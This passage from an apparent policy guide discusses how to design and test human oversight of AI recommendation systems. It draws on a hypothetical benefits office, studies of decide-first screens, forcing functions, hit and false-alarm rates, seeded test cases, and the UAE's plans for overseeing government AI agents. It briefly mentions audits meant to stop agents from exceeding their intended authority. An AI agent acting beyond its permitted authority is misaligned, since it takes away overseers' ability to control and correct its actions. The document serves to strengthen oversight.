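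The order made little difference to critical or life-threatening findings, perhaps because the radiologists looked hard for those anyway. The exact size of any effect is uncertain because the study had 19 participants and the researchers chose difficult images. Among the studies with lay participants that Fogliato and colleagues summarise, one found that deciding first slightly improved accuracy and another found no difference.

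The radiologists who decided first took no longer over the task. The benefits office could expect the same if its caseworkers already read the documents properly, because they would just be reading them at a different point in the review. Deciding first would add time mainly to reviews that had been nominal before.

#### What disagreement is worth

The better argument for deciding first is that it reveals disagreements. Suppose again that caseworkers working alone are wrong in 8% of cases and the system in 5%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Of 500 applications a day, only the caseworker would be wrong in 38, only the system in 23, and both in 2. The office would see 61 disagreements, each involving a mistake by either the caseworker or the system.

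Caseworkers should not settle all of these cases themselves, since the radiologists seldom changed their minds. The office could send the cases to a colleague who doesn't know which answer came from the system. The EDPS describes a similar arrangement, in which two people assess a case in parallel without knowing each other's decision. At six minutes each, 61 cases would take 366 minutes, slightly more than one extra reviewer could handle in a day. If the colleague were always right, only two mistakes a day would remain. In practice there would be more, because a caseworker can also misread a faint payslip that the system misread.

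#### When the order goes wrong

The office has to hide some recommendations to award as well as recommendations to refuse. Hiding only the refusals, which do the most harm, would save effort, but caseworkers would soon realise that a hidden recommendation means "refuse", and the hiding would achieve nothing.

When advice is delayed, reviewers can also finish before they see it. In an experiment on time-critical medical decisions, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants could answer before the recommendation appeared. They had already answered and moved on in 103 of the 306 decisions where it would have been correct. A caseworker with a long queue might do the same, so the office should not let her close a case until she has seen any disagreement between her decision and the recommendation.

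Sometimes nobody decides whether reviewers see the AI's recommendation before or after forming their own view. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers 148 radiologists who received AI alerts about possible blood clots in the lungs. The alerts nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so the AI worked as a check during the reading. Whether a radiologist had already formed a view by then depended on how quickly they worked. An office that wants an independent first judgement has to withhold the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has made one.

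### Steps that make people stop and think

Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought the idea to decisions made with AI and tested three versions:

- The person waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion.
- The person saw the suggestion only after clicking a button to request it.
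- The person decided first, then saw the suggestion and could change her answer.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient that had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in three-quarters of the meals. Some participants received the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score, and some had no AI.

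| Arrangement | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| One of the three forcing steps | 57% | 27% |

Forcing people to think raised the share of the AI's mistakes that they corrected more than threefold, but they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that they also rejected more good suggestions. That trade-off could still suit the benefits office, where doubting a correct refusal does far less harm than accepting a wrong one.

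Participants found the forcing steps more complex, and on the meals where the AI was wrong, they tended to do better with the designs they liked and trusted less. An office that chooses a screen by asking caseworkers which one they prefer may therefore choose one that helps them catch fewer mistakes. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy demanding thought clearly did better with the forcing steps when the AI was wrong.

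None of the three steps did significantly better than the others, so the office can choose between them by their side effects. A 30-second wait on each of 500 daily cases would take 250 minutes, nearly all of one reviewer's working capacity, and leave no record. Showing the recommendation only on request requires nothing extra, but the system is pointless if the caseworker never asks. Having the caseworker decide before seeing the recommendation leaves a record of her judgment, which the office can compare with the recommendation.

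#### Questions about the AI's reasoning

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions instead of delays. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plan for a writing task and the draft based on it. Three of the five tasks contained a planted error. Before finishing, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind steps of the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

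People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than people who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, the assumptions question was associated with less accurate feedback than no question at all. The experiment is therefore weak support for questions of this kind.

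Their interviews with 12 other people were more encouraging about whether people would accept the questions. Only one preferred to have none, although another found the what-if question "more mental work than I expected". People often went back to the source material because of the questions, including some who had barely looked at it before. That may be the questions' most useful effect, and an office can get it more directly by asking about the source material.

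A written reason is probably the easiest step for offices to add, but neither experiment tested it. A box labelled "reason for decision" encourages stock phrases such as "income too high", which a caseworker can copy from the recommendation. The office would do better to ask for one fact and the document that proves it. The caseworker can't easily answer that without opening the file, and a colleague can check the answer later.

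### Confidence scores and sets of answers

A caseworker could use a confidence score to decide which recommendations to spend time on. The score is useful only if it matches how often the recommendations are right, so that about nine in ten of those marked "90%" are correct. The office can check this on old applications with known answers.

The EDPS recommends confidence scores, but the evidence for them is mixed. In the experiment with meals, people who saw a score when the AI was uncertain did no better than people who saw only its explanation. In the three ambiguous tests on Fok and Weld's list, people who saw the AI's answer with a score did better than people alone or the AI alone. A score may also be hard to act on, because a caseworker who reads "82%" knows that the system's answer is somewhat uncertain but doesn't know the reason.

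The office can use conformal prediction to show the reviewer which answers remain open. Suppose the system chooses between a full award, a partial award and a refusal, and gives each a probability. The office takes 99 old applications and notes the probability the system gave to the correct answer in each. It ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 95th, say 0.20. For each new application, the system then shows the reviewer every answer with a probability of at least 0.20. If the new applications resemble the old ones, this set will include the correct answer at least 95% of the time on average.

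| Application | Full award | Partial award | Refusal | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with regular payslips | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 | Full award |
| Cleaner with three employers | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.40 | Partial award or refusal |
| Tenant whose old job is still in the income register | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | Refusal |

In the cleaner's case, an ordinary system would recommend a partial award, and a hurried caseworker might accept it. When the system gives a set of two possible answers instead, the caseworker has to find out what distinguishes them, probably by working out which employers still pay the cleaner.

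In the tenant's case, the system gives a wrong answer a very high probability because it calculates its probabilities as if the register entry were correct. The office should therefore use the sets to decide which applications caseworkers spend the most time on, not which ones they can skip.

The 95% is also an average, which can hide a much lower figure for one group. If the sets contained the correct answer for 97% of employees but only 77% of self-employed applicants, and one applicant in ten were self-employed, the overall figure would still be 95%. The analyst would have to calculate the figure separately for each group.

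The EDPS warns that a system may detect that it is very uncertain and carry on, unless its designers have built in a way to pass the case to a person. In its example, which is close to the benefits office, a welfare system should alert an operator when income records conflict with the income an applicant declared. Because this check compares two sources and needs no probabilities, it could catch the tenant's case when the confidence score could not.

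### Information the system did not use

Suppose two tenants have the same entry in the income register, 2,400 a month. One still earns that much, but the other lost her job in March. The system gives both the same recommendation, explanation and confidence score. If the caseworker sees only these and the register entry, she can't tell the two applications apart. She has to treat them alike, so she will be wrong about one of them no matter how skilled she is or how long she looks.

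To find an error in the system's inputs, a reviewer needs information that doesn't come from those inputs. The child-welfare workers who noticed faulty risk scores could look up the family's history, and the participants in the meal experiment could look at a photograph of the food. In that experiment, the simulated AI's mistakes came from failing to recognise an ingredient. Its explanation gave accurate figures for replacing the wrong food, so the mistake was visible only in the photograph, however carefully participants studied the explanation.

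Information can look independent when it isn't. If the system reads a faint 3 on a payslip as an 8 and the screen displays the extracted figure, the caseworker sees a clear but wrong number, and she needs the scan itself to catch the error. An AI-written summary of an applicant's letter may likewise leave out the sentence that matters. A payslip and a register entry can also agree because the same employer supplied both. A bank statement or a phone call to the applicant would then be a better check than a second reviewer looking at the same screen.

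Original documents take time to read, and the EDPS advises against overloading an operator with information. A reasonable compromise is to show the originals for the two or three facts on which the decision depends and keep the rest one click away. This can fail if the system chooses those facts, because it won't select a letter that it failed to identify as important. The screen should therefore also list every document that arrived after the last update to the register, whether or not the system used it.

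### What overseers ask for

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied what would help people check an AI system's work. In four workshops, 12 people with grading experience had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They then designed their ideal screen for the task on paper.

Most reviewers began by regrading every answer themselves, and soon found they could not finish. Some then looked for answers where they expected the AI to be weak, such as unusual answers and those given full marks or none. Others looked for students who would fail because of a harsh mark. A few chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. This helps nobody, but it is predictable when people have too much to do and no priorities.

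The participants wanted four things:

- a clear account of their role and responsibilities
- some understanding of the AI's abilities and how it reached its marks
- a contribution that mattered
- contact with other overseers and with the AI.

All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers. One participant wanted to begin where the AI had the lowest confidence, "where they need me most".

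Two groups left out the buttons to accept or reject each answer, which they felt drew them back into grading, and kept only a button to finish the whole task. This design suits a person on the loop, but the benefits office's caseworkers have to decide every case. Their screen can still ask them to choose an award or a refusal, as they would without the system, instead of offering an "accept" button.

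Some of the features participants asked for would probably weaken oversight. Participants wanted the AI to appear as a colleague, in one design as a penguin that danced when a student's answer was good. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI could increase bias and overreliance. Progress bars were also popular, but a bar that fills with each closed case rewards speed, and one group removed theirs.

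The participants were students and young researchers who had never used AI for grading. Nobody tested whether their designs would catch more errors, so the workshops are better evidence of what makes the work bearable. That still matters for oversight, because several participants felt bored, tired or useless within 20 minutes, and caseworkers do this kind of work all day.

### Two screens for one application

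The tenant whose old job is still in the register has applied for housing support. Her file contains a letter from her former employer, dated 28 March, confirming that her job has ended. The system missed the letter and recommends a refusal.

#### A screen that makes approval easy

The caseworker opens the application and sees "REFUSE" in large letters, with "97% confident" beneath it. A bar chart shows that income contributed most to the recommendation. A table below the chart lists the figures the system extracted, including an income of 2,400 a month. The letter is in a separate program, in a folder with 11 other documents.

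A green "Confirm" button is already selected, so pressing Enter sends the refusal and opens the next application. To disagree, the caseworker must open a menu, choose "Override", write at least 50 words and name her team leader. A counter shows that she has closed 31 of today's 50 cases.

If the income is the only error on this screen, a caseworker who reads every word will not find it. She would have to look elsewhere, and she has no reason to. The office could still truthfully describe the screen as explainable, with a confidence score and a human in the loop.

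#### A screen that supports checking

The caseworker opens the application and sees the register entry beside the most recent documents in their original form. A line above them reads: "Register last updated 10 February. One later document: employer's letter, 28 March." An ordinary program produces that line by comparing dates.

She enters the tenant's current income, rent and household size, and selects the document that supports each figure. She then chooses "award", "refuse" or "ask the applicant". The three buttons are the same size and colour, and none is already selected. She has read the letter, so she enters an income of zero and chooses "award".

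The system's recommendation appears only now, and the screen highlights where her figures differ from the system's: "Your figure for income: 0, from the letter of 28 March. System's figure: 2,400, from the register." Each figure links to its source. She can correct her own figure if she has made a mistake. Otherwise the application goes to a colleague, who sees both figures and their sources but not who supplied each figure. A button marked "report a fault" sends the case to the analyst, who can check whether the system is missing other letters like this one.

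Agreeing with the system takes as many clicks as disagreeing. The applications arrive in mixed order, so the caseworker cannot guess the system's recommendation from an application's place in the queue. No counter shows how many she has closed.

Typing three figures and selecting their sources on the slower screen might add a minute to each case. Over 500 cases that is 500 minutes, which would require nearly two more reviewers, in addition to the one who settles disagreements. The office could recover some of that time by having an ordinary program calculate the award from the figures the caseworker has entered, and by dropping steps that turn out to catch no errors.

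The best reason to use the second screen is that it shows the original documents, since the caseworker could not have found this mistake without them. The evidence for hiding the recommendation is weaker, because the experiments found that it made people's judgments more independent but little more accurate. Nobody has compared these two screens, but the office could do so in a week by giving each screen to half of its caseworkers and having both groups review the same 40 practice files.

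## Measuring whether oversight works

Suppose the benefits office has used its system for a month, and no colleague reviews each caseworker's decision. The system made 10,000 recommendations, and caseworkers overrode 775 of them. The director can report an override rate of 7.75%, which looks good next to the Polish advisers' 0.58% but doesn't show how many of the overrides were right.

### Hits and false alarms

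Two rates separate the good overrides from the bad ones:

H (hit rate) = wrong outputs overridden ÷ all wrong outputs

F (false-alarm rate) = correct outputs overridden ÷ all correct outputs

Suppose 5% of the month's recommendations were wrong, as in the office's tests, and the caseworkers had an H of 60% and an F of 5%.

| Recommendation | Overridden | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
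| Correct | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 775 | 9,225 | 10,000 |

The caseworkers fixed 300 errors, missed 200 and added 475 of their own. The office therefore made 675 wrong decisions, compared with the 500 it would have made by following the system every time. Even a 5% false-alarm rate added more errors than the caseworkers fixed, because it applies to 19 times as many recommendations as the hit rate does.

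The caseworkers break even when they fix as many errors as they add:

H × 500 = F × 9,500, so F = H ÷ 19

If caseworkers catch 60% of the errors (H), they break even when they override about 3.2% of the correct recommendations (F). For any system, the break-even F is H × p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the share of outputs that are wrong. In this example, even caseworkers who caught every error would do more harm than good if they overrode more than 5.3% of the correct recommendations.

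If the supplier improved the system so that only 1% of its recommendations were wrong, the break-even F would fall to 0.6%. Caseworkers who had been useful before the update could then start making things worse, even if they worked exactly as before.

### When a wrong refusal costs more

So far, every error has counted the same. But a tenant can lose her home because of a wrong refusal, so suppose the office considers that error five times as bad as a wrongful payment. The factor of five is a value judgement, and the director should be ready to defend it.

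The system recommended 4,000 refusals, 200 of them wrong. Overriding a wrong refusal now prevents five units of harm, while overriding a correct one causes a wrongful payment, or one unit. The break-even is 5 × H × 200 = F × 3,800. For the 6,000 recommended awards, 300 of them wrong, the costs are the other way round, and the break-even is H × 300 = 5 × F × 5,700. With an H of 60%, this gives:

| Recommendation | Break-even F, equal costs | Break-even F, wrong refusal five times as bad |
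|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 3.2% | 15.8% |
| Award | 3.2% | 0.6% |

If the caseworkers' F is 5% for both kinds of recommendation, their work on refusals is worthwhile. They prevent 120 wrong refusals but cause 190 wrongful payments. On awards, they stop 180 wrongful payments but refuse 285 tenants who were entitled to support. Together with the 80 wrong refusals they miss, this means the office wrongly refuses 365 tenants in the month, compared with 200 if the system had decided alone.

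Giving more weight to wrong refusals therefore justifies overriding refusals readily and awards only on strong evidence. It doesn't justify more overrides in general. The office had already considered moving awards to a later check, and this is another reason to do so.

### Sensitivity and the tendency to intervene

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. It separates sensitivity, how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, how readily she reports an error on given evidence. The usual measure of sensitivity is:

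d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a percentage into the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations above or below the mean. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is about −1.64. For the benefits office, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. A d′ of zero would mean that caseworkers overrode wrong and correct recommendations equally often, as they would if they decided by tossing a coin.

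The tendency to intervene has its own measure, the criterion:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

Here it is about 0.7. A positive value means the caseworkers want a fair amount of evidence before they override, and a negative value means they override on little evidence. People with the same sensitivity can produce very different results, as these three versions of the office show, all with a d′ of 1.9.

| Caseworkers | H | F | Override rate | Wrong decisions |
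|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override seldom | 33% | 1% | 2.6% | 428 |
| Override as in the example | 60% | 5% | 7.75% | 675 |
| Override often | 81% | 15% | 18.3% | 1,522 |

If all errors are equally bad, the caseworkers who miss two-thirds of them do best, but an office that judged caseworkers only by hit rate would choose the ones who do worst.

The distinction also matters when an office tests a new screen. Suppose the hit rate rises from 60% to 70%, but the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 9%. Sensitivity has hardly changed, so the screen has made caseworkers more suspicious without helping them see which recommendations are wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on language models that act as overseers, makes the general point that a single accuracy score cannot distinguish a change in suspicion from a change in sensitivity. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), studies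 of AI interfaces often measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, which does not show whether a design has changed how much evidence people require.

Poor results on the two measures need different remedies. If sensitivity is low, the caseworkers need better documents, more training or more time. If they can tell good recommendations from bad ones but override too rarely, the cause may be a manager who punishes overrides. Gaube and colleagues list the perceived downsides of errors and interventions among the factors that shape how overseers interpret evidence.

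An appendix to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains how to calculate the best criterion for a given level of sensitivity, based on how common errors are and how good or bad each outcome is. If a wrong refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, caseworkers with a d′ of 1.9 do best on refusals with an H of about 60% and an F of about 5%, which are the rates they already have. They should almost never override awards.

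These calculations assume that the evidence of error follows bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of benefit files. The office should therefore report H and F themselves and use d′ mainly to compare designs. It also needs a correction for small samples, since z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases. A trainee who caught all ten errors would then have a hit rate of 10.5 ÷ 11, or 95%. The same correction applies to false alarms.

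Langer, Baum and Schlicker also count unfair outputs as errors, but point out that somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before testing whether people can detect them. In the benefits office, unfairness mostly shows up in the analyst's weekly figures, so the office should test the analyst as well. It could give her a copy of the figures in which refusals of self-employed applicants have risen by a quarter, and see whether she notices and how long she takes to have the recommendations suspended.

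### Finding errors nobody knows about

The office can easily count its overrides, but it doesn't know which recommendations were wrong, so it needs caseworkers to find them. It has four ways to identify the wrong ones, each with different gaps.

| Method | What the office learns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases: files with known errors, placed among real ones | The hit rate, quickly and cheaply | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
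| Blind second review of real files | Which overrides were right, and some errors that caseworkers accepted | Errors that both reviewers make |
| Appeals | Real wrong refusals, with the applicant's own evidence | Wrongful payments, and people who don't appeal |
| Later outcomes, such as corrected income records | Errors that no document showed at the time | Anything that later records don't reveal, and everything until they arrive |

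An organization can count appeals at no extra cost, but a fall in appeals could mean either fewer wrong refusals or a more confusing refusal letter. Later outcomes are even harder to use in lending, because a bank sees repayment only from the people it lent to and never learns whether those it refused would have repaid.

Seeded cases save time because uncaught errors are rare among real files. In the example, 200 of the 9,225 accepted recommendations are wrong, or about one in 46. A senior caseworker would have to review about 4,600 accepted files to find 100 missed errors, which would take 460 hours at six minutes each. At the same pace, caseworkers can review 100 cases with seeded errors in ten hours.

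Suppose they catch 60 of the 100. The estimated hit rate is 60%, but chance alone makes it uncertain:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) = 0.096

The 95% margin is therefore about 10 points either way, and the true rate probably lies between 50% and 70%. Halving the margin would take 400 seeded errors. The office should measure refusals and awards separately if mistakes in one do more harm than mistakes in the other. With 50 seeded errors of each kind, the margin for each rate would be about 14 points.

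Seeded errors reveal nothing about false alarms. For those, a senior caseworker can take 200 of the month's 775 overrides, mix them with 200 accepted files, and decide all 400 without seeing the recommendation or the first caseworker's decision. The accepted files stop her from assuming that every file is in dispute. Suppose she finds that 39% of the overrides were right. The office can then estimate everything else:

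1. About 300 of the 775 overrides were right and 475 were wrong.
2. If those 300 are 60% of the system's errors, the system made about 500.
3. The other 9,500 recommendations were correct, so F is 475 ÷ 9,500, or 5%.

The second step depends on the seeded errors being as hard to spot as real ones. If caseworkers catch only 40% of real errors, the system made about 750 and they missed 450, more than twice as many as the office thinks. The senior caseworker also makes mistakes, so when she disagrees with the first decision, a third person should look at the documents before anyone counts an error.

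A caseworker who overrides the system can also get the answer wrong, for example by changing a refusal to a full award when the tenant was entitled to a partial one. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter 2023) describes an experiment in which an explanation helped more people identify a biased algorithm but did not improve their decisions on average. The office should therefore record separately whether the caseworker noticed the seeded error and whether she reached the right answer.

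### Threat images at airports

Airports have used seeded cases for years. Software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, she examines the bag again without it, so the test does not replace the real check.

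Airports typically do this for 1% to 4% of bags. Besides measuring performance, the projections show screeners threats more often, which should make threats easier to notice. They also give screeners feedback that they would otherwise rarely get.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested how well the results measure screeners' performance. They analysed 1,199,838 projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. A screener's score became reasonably reliable (a reliability of 0.7) after about 100 projections, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than one in ten on average. At a reliability of 0.7, 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflects real differences between them and the rest is noise.

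That is enough for a rough first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual. They found that reliability grew with the number of projections as predicted by a standard formula, which implies that a screener would need about 170 projections to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9.

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting fake images. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners' scores on projected threats predicted their covert test results. This is the best reason to think that seeded cases can measure real vigilance. However, an earlier study found a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another.

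The airport system recorded only hits and misses, so it measured the hit rate (H) but not the false-alarm rate (F). This omission matters less at an airport than in a benefits office, because a false alarm at a checkpoint usually leads to a bag search, while a false alarm on a benefits award can leave a tenant without money for rent.

### Objections to planting errors

Planting errors deceives staff, and caseworkers may reasonably resent it. The airport in the study removed most of the deception by telling screeners that it used projected threats to monitor their performance, so they know that tests occur but not when. The benefits office could also tell caseworkers about the tests, agree the rules with them beforehand, and reveal each seeded case as soon as the caseworker has decided it. Secret tests would do more damage, especially where staff already expect management to use overrides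 against them.

It would also be unfair to discipline anyone over the results. With ten reviewers and 100 seeded errors a month, each reviewer sees about ten, and the margin of error on one person's hit rate is about 30 percentage points. If the airport's figures applied here, it would take ten months to reach even the lower standard of reliability. The monthly result is better for judging the team, the screen and the workload.

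Seeded cases may also look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images with threats projected into them. About a third had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. At least one of these faults appeared in 65% of the images of loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of the images of bags. Screeners who learn to spot such faults can score well without getting better at finding real threats.

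The benefits office doesn't have to invent errors, because it can reuse real wrong recommendations from the trial month, with new names and dates, as it does in its practice files. The hard part is that a good caseworker may phone the tenant or the employer to check something. The office needs a colleague to answer those calls, or a rule that any caseworker who asks for a number is told the case is a test. An ordinary program must also stop seeded cases from triggering a payment or a letter.

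Reviewers may still learn to recognise the tests. If every reused file contains an error, a caseworker who recognises one knows that its recommendation is wrong, so the office should also reuse 100 files with correct recommendations. At the airport, the two libraries held about 1,000 threat images each, and the airport replaced at least 10% of them every year. An office can check how well its tests are disguised by occasionally asking caseworkers to guess which of yesterday's files were tests. If they guess much better than chance, the hit rate overstates how well they catch errors in ordinary files.

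Testing also changes what it measures, because people who expect tests pay more attention. This helps as long as the tests continue. If an office runs them for one month before an inspection and then stops, it cannot assume that the hit rate will stay the same.

### What to compare the result with

A hit rate of 60% means little unless we know what would have happened otherwise. Walter's minimum test compares outcomes under human oversight with those that would have followed without human intervention. The seminar report by Langer and colleagues likewise proposes measuring a system's performance with and without oversight. The office should also measure how caseworkers perform without the system.

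| Arrangement | Wrong decisions per 10,000 | How the office finds out |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 500 | Compares logged recommendations with the right answers |
| Caseworkers alone | 800 | Checks batches that caseworkers decided without recommendations |
| Caseworkers with the system | 675 | Checks final decisions |

A director who compared only the last two rows could report that AI had cut errors by 16%, even though caseworkers using the system made 35% more errors than it would have made alone. Published experiments on people working with AI show the same pattern on average.

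Comparing oversight with the system alone requires checking only the overrides, because the two arrangements gave the same result wherever the caseworker accepted the recommendation. If all errors are equally bad, oversight helps when more than half of the overrides are right. The senior caseworker found that 39% of a sample of 200 were right, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so the office can be fairly confident that its caseworkers are adding errors overall. If a wrong refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, overriding recommended refusals is worthwhile when more than one in six of those overrides is right, but overriding recommended awards is worthwhile only when more than five in six are.

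If the result is bad, the office could keep the oversight and add the colleague's blind check, which this example left out. Suppose the colleague upheld 90% of the right overrides and 30% of the wrong ones. H would fall to 54%, but F would fall to 1.5%, and the office would make about 370 wrong decisions, fewer than either the system or the caseworkers alone. The assumed percentages are optimistic, but the office could test the check with the same seeded cases before adopting it.

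### A record for the auditor

An auditor who arrives a year later can't watch the reviews take place, so the office has to keep a record of each case. Six entries would be enough:

- the recommendation, and the version of the system that produced it
- what the caseworker decided before and after seeing it
- the document she relied on
- when she opened and closed the file
- whether the case was a test
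- the right answer, if the office later learned it, and how.

The office should also fill in a one-page summary each month. For the month in the example, it might look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Recommendations | 10,000 (4,000 refusals, 6,000 awards) |
| Overrides | 775 (310 of refusals, 465 of awards) |
| Seeded errors caught | 60 of 100 |
| Sampled overrides that were right | 78 of 200 |
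| Estimated wrong decisions | System alone 500, caseworkers alone 800, together 675 |
| Changes during the month | No system update; two new caseworkers |
| Action | Colleague to review overrides of awards from next month |

The last line matters because monthly measurements only document a harmful result unless the office acts on them. In their seminar report, Langer and colleagues also propose tracking costs and how long problems take to resolve, which the office could add once it has the basic figures.

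Access to the results should depend on a person's role. Each caseworker should see her own results with the right answers, because Walter found feedback on past decisions more promising than explanations. Her team leader should see only the team's figures. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their hit rates, and a benefits office that did the same with caseworkers would encourage them to override the system more often, whether or not it was wrong. The analyst and the compliance officer need the full record, and the supplier needs the missed errors with personal details removed. The director should sign the summary. An outside auditor or regulator should be able to ask for the files behind it, and the public should at least see the totals.

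A UAE bank could keep the same record for its loan decisions and use the hit rate to show how well its oversight corrects errors, which is the purpose of oversight under principle 6 of the charter.

### Should the law require tests?

Walter argued in February 2023, while the EU AI Act was still a proposal, that tests of human oversight should be mandatory for every high-risk system as part of the conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the law's requirements. Walter also argued that the law should limit or prohibit reliance on human oversight if people could not prevent the harm or made it worse. An article in The Parliament Magazine from the same period went further and called for mandatory randomised controlled trials. It argued that nobody should deploy a system in its existing form if oversight could not prevent its biases.

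Article 14 does not require providers to show that overseers catch errors. EU rules for airport security are stricter. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must take further training and pass a test before they can screen again.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives several reasons not to rely on empirical tests everywhere. They need people trained in experimental methods, results from one workplace may not apply in another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them after a system update or a change of staff. When a test measures fairness, there may be no agreed right answer to score against. Checklists are cheaper, but an auditor could tick "has received adequate training" for an overseer who catches nothing. The paper also warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.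 It suggests combining the two methods, with an empirical test when the checklist result is unclear.

The objection that testing takes too much staff time is weaker for a large office. Reviewing 10,000 files a month at six minutes each takes 1,000 hours. The 200 reused files would add 20 hours and the blind review of 400 files another 40, so the test would add about 6% to review time, plus the work of preparing the files. A small employer that screens 50 applicants a year could never collect 100 seeded errors of its own, so it would have to rely on tests that the provider or a trade body ran with similar employers.

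However, a provider's test cannot replace a large deployer's own. The provider can show that trained people using its interface catch errors when they have six minutes per file, but it can't know that the office will hire two reviewers instead of ten. A legal duty to test would therefore need to also cover deployers and require a new test when the caseload or the system changes substantially.

Gaube and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the field still needed to establish ways to evaluate and monitor whether oversight is effective, and participants in the German seminar planned a software toolkit to make oversight testable. Regulators could start more narrowly by requiring large deployers to report how many planted errors their overseers caught and how many of the overseers' overrides were right.

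## Overseeing AI agents that act on their own

The benefits office's system makes a recommendation and waits for a caseworker. An AI agent takes a series of actions itself. By the time anyone looks at a case, the agent may already have written to an employer, charged a fee and changed a record. The UAE's federal government plans to use agents in half of its work, which will test what its charter's sentence on human oversight means in practice.

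### The plan for half of government

In April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's Prime Minister, set a target of moving 50% of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. He said that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", according to Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*. Gulf News reported that he also said AI could manage operations and carry out sequences of actions without human intervention.

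The Cabinet approved a framework in May, with dedicated teams in government entities, performance indicators and a training programme for 80,000 federal employees. Two days after the Cabinet unveiled the training, the government launched its first four agents, according to The National:

- The tax auditing agent helps to verify and review data.
- The procurement agent supports the teams that buy goods and services.
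- The customer happiness agent finds information for staff who deal with the public.
- The technical support agent manages IT services and helps technical teams solve problems.

Most of these sound like assistants to staff, which is more modest than the April announcement. On 25 November 2026 the Cabinet approved a strategy for AI agents and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal entities will build and run them. This latest decision is also worded more modestly, as the 50% target now refers to models "supported by" AI agents, according to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), a report from the state news agency WAM. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the UAE company Reem Finance, had told Computer Weekly that 50% was achievable if it included services in which AI only assists.

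The definition matters for oversight because a tax office could meet the looser target either with auditors who use an agent to look up invoices but decide everything themselves, or with an agent that decides alone. Both would count equally towards the 50%, but an agent that decides alone needs a very different kind of overseer.

The strategy's other targets include halving the time government operations take and improving the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%. The accuracy target needs a baseline, because an office that is already right 95% of the time can't become 90% more accurate, although it could make 90% fewer errors. None of the targets WAM lists concerns how many of the agents' errors people catch.

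### What the minister described

Omar Al Olama, the Minister of State for AI, gave the fullest public account of how the government will oversee its agents at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai on 14 October 2026. He said that every federal agent must connect to an "agent control tower", which logs each action the agent takes and each "thought" that leads to it. Both humans and other AI agents audit the federal agents continuously. According to Gulf News, the audits are meant to stop agents from exceeding their intended authority. Al Olama compared the agents' permissions to those in banks, where the level of authority required depends on the amount and one person checks what another has prepared.

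Officials also sorted government services by how much harm a mistake could do. Al Olama said about 70% of services, such as passport renewal, are low-risk enough to tolerate some use of AI. For the other 30%, he said, the risk of a mistake is higher than the government will accept, so "we're not even looking at them" (Khaleej Times, *'No $ sign on human life'*, 2026).

According to Khaleej Times, he set a firm rule that no AI agent may make a decision that could affect a person's livelihood, "especially at this point", because nobody knows the technology's true capabilities.

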